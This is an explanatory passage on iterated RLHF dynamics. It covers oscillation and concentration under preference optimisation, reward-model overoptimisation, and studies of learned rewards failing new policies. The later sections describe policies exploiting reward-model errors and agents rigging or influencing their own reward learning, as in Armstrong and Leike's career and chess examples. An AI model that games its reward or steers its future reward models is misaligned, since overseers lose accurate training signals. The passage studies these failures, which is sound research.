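In a single round, μ can determine which answer ranks first. A majority winner is an answer that most people prefer to each of the others. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ ranks the majority winner first for all preferences that have one. But for any given preferences with a majority winner, some μ does. If nearly every sampled answer is the winner, the winner ties with itself and every other answer loses more often than it wins. In the earlier example of a bold, a plain and a poor answer, the bold one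 was the majority winner, but the plain one ranked first under equal sampling. If the plain and poor answers are sampled equally often, the bold answer ranks first once it makes up more than 56% of the samples.

No μ can reverse the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the others. Even then, sampling good answers more often can make IPO's policy more extreme. Take three answers with Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −4. The two good answers do about equally well against the poor one, so comparisons with it do little to distinguish them. When the poor answer's share of the samples falls from a third to 10%, with the rest split evenly, the difference between the good answers' average win rates rises from 0.158 to 0.209. At β = 0.1, this raises the policy's odds of giving the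 better answer rather than the second-best from 4.8 to 8.1.

For repeated rounds, Chen and colleagues add two settings. The share λ of sampled answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The number α controls how far the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that is always the latest policy. There are three main results:

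- **Convergence.** For any preferences, the policy settles if α + λN/(2β) < 1, where N measures how far the preference table is from indifference.
- **Oscillation.** For a three-answer cycle with every preference at ½ + a, the balanced policy is unstable if α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.
- **Concentration.** If preferences are strictly strongly transitive and α = 1, all the probability ends up on the top answer. If α is below 1, the policy stops short of that, but comes closer as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

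For the 60% cycle with λ = 1 and α = 0, these conditions guarantee convergence when β is above 0.087 and rule it out when β is below 0.058.

Chen and colleagues also simulated the updates on tables built from the HelpSteer ratings, with four answers per prompt. As α or λ/β increased, oscillation became stronger for the 118 cyclic tables, and the policies became more concentrated for the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. To build the tables, they compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen attribute, such as helpfulness, which creates cycles that people judging whole answers might not produce. The simulations show how the updates behave, but not how common cycles are in real preferences.

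### What carries over to a separate reward model

Their appendix on direct preference optimization is closer to ordinary reward modelling. It replaces the average win rate with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score. A separate reward model leads to the same update if it can assign any score to each answer, it is trained on plenty of labels, all from the current round, and the policy reaches its optimum.

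Like Munos and colleagues, Chen and colleagues find that this fit is independent of μ only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The preferences in the last example do, so the widening gap does not carry over, and a reward model learns a gap of 1 between the two good answers under either mix.

The oscillation also occurs with Bradley-Terry scores, and it begins at a higher β. The condition becomes α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1, because near a tie a Bradley-Terry score is about four times the corresponding difference in win rate. The 60% cycle is now unstable for β up to 0.23. The table shows the update at β = 0.1 with λ = 1 and α = 0, when B is twice as common as A or C in the first set of comparisons.

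| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 74% |
| 3 | 1% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 69% | 31% | 1% |

Every label matches the labeller's actual preference, and every reward model is the best Bradley-Terry fit to its data. The highest-scoring answer still keeps changing, because each policy makes one answer common and the next reward model gives the highest score to whichever answer beats that one.

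Taking more of the answers from a fixed source stops this. In the example, the balanced mix becomes stable against small disturbances once λ is below 43%. The general guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for direct preference optimization would require λ below 0.3% here. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds also helps. By the same calculation, small disturbances start to shrink once the pool holds four equal-sized batches.

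The policy can concentrate on one answer even when the reward model is exactly right. Suppose β = 1 and the reward model always gives the correct gap of 1.39 between two answers. With a fixed reference that produces both equally often, the policy's odds of giving the better answer stay at 4 to 1. If each policy becomes the next reference, the odds go from 4 to 16 to 64 and keep growing. For α below 1, the log-odds settle at the gap divided by β(1 − α), so α = 0.9 has the same long-run effect as dividing β by 10.

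### Learned rewards that fail a new policy

A concentrated policy also leaves gaps in the data used to train the reward model for its successor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated agents in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model on comparisons of behaviour from a policy trained alongside it, and used a known true reward to generate the labels. They then froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

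In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the original policy better under the true reward but the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between good runs. The researchers suggest that the reward model overfitted to these and guided untrained policies poorly. The effect did not appear in their simpler test environment.

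That simpler environment had two rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data included little about the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave it a high score by accident. Many new policies trained with a single network earned almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. A language-model policy usually starts from a fine-tuned model, so it needs less guidance than a randomly initialized policy, but a new base model may still write answers that the old comparisons don't cover.

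Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found similar failures without training a new policy. Their simulated robot starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, samples 256 variations of its plan, and uses a learned reward to choose among them. On a drawer-opening task, the imitating policy had a true return of 898. Hard search, which relies almost entirely on the highest-scoring plans, reduced this to 504 with a reward model trained on 500 synthetic labels. With a reward model trained on 300 human labels, the return fell to 216 and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

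The model with synthetic labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 97% for the model with human labels. That accuracy did not predict how poorly the first model would score the robot's own candidate plans, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

The human labels worked poorly partly because of which pairs had a preference. The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose labelled the pairs by true return instead, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, whether they kept all 300 pairs or dropped 55 at random. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and labelled the rest by true return, the robot never opened the drawer. The robot has to choose between similar plans, so dropping close pairs removes the comparisons it most needs.

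### Fresh labels on current answers

The same loop can repair these errors, because a policy that exploits an overrated answer produces it often, and annotators can then reject it. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on plans from a robot already searching with a preliminary reward model. Hard search then reached 834 instead of 504. When they also penalised disagreement among five reward models, it reached 975, about the same as with 2,000 labels collected in advance.

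Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed the full loop for language models through four rounds. Companies use iterated RLHF widely, but they call their study the first systematic investigation of how overoptimisation develops across rounds. A policy is overoptimised when its reward model score rises without it giving people more of what they want. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotators, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts.

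Overoptimisation fell over the rounds, but a little remained after the fourth under every design. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Restarting each policy from the same fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier ones often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

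This is good evidence that fresh labels correct errors that a fixed dataset would leave in place. It doesn't test the oscillation described above. The simulated annotator gave each answer a single score, so its preferences could not form a cycle, and its judgements never changed in response to the policy.

Fresh labels help only if the policy or another source produces answers that the reward model misjudges. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train one language model to write an answer and another to write an alternative on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees as much as possible. The first model learns to write answers that make such disagreement difficult. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this training increased the share of comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and predicted the wrong winner. Such comparisons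 are good candidates for human labelling. But this method misses errors that all the ensemble members share. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, shared errors made the disagreement among five reward models understate the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

### Effects that a policy is rewarded for producing

In the 60% cycle, each policy trains on a frozen reward model. Its answers affect the next dataset, and therefore the next reward model, but this doesn't change the policy's own reward. Training does reward the policy for exploiting errors in the current reward model. If annotators tend to prefer misleading answers, the reward model learns that preference and gives such answers higher scores. The policy has an incentive to steer future reward models only if its training also counts the rewards those models will give.

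*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents with this incentive, which learn their reward function while maximising it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by an extra point under either goal. The paper calls a learning process riggable when the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it learns.

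In one experiment, agents learned on a small grid where each step cost 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent learned not to ask, because staying uncertain let it value the banker's money at 5, half of 10. Its expected return was 4.9, but its return under the correct goal was −0.1. An agent that treated the mother's answer as a fixed fact earned 0.9.

An agent can gain by influencing its reward function even if it can't change that function on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for the two colours without changing which one it will play. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent now earns the reward by losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than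 winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, uninfluenceable, in which the reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

They propose to meet this condition by using the reward function that people would have specified if the agent had never been switched on. For a reward model, the closest equivalent is to use only comparisons of answers the policy did not help produce, judged by people it has not influenced. That would give up the fresh labels on current answers that corrected errors in the simulations. Ordinary retraining can keep those labels without rewarding the policy for influencing them, as long as each policy is trained only against the current reward model. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly keep the policies that score best once the reward model has been updated, because that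 selects for influence on the next model even though no single training run rewards it.
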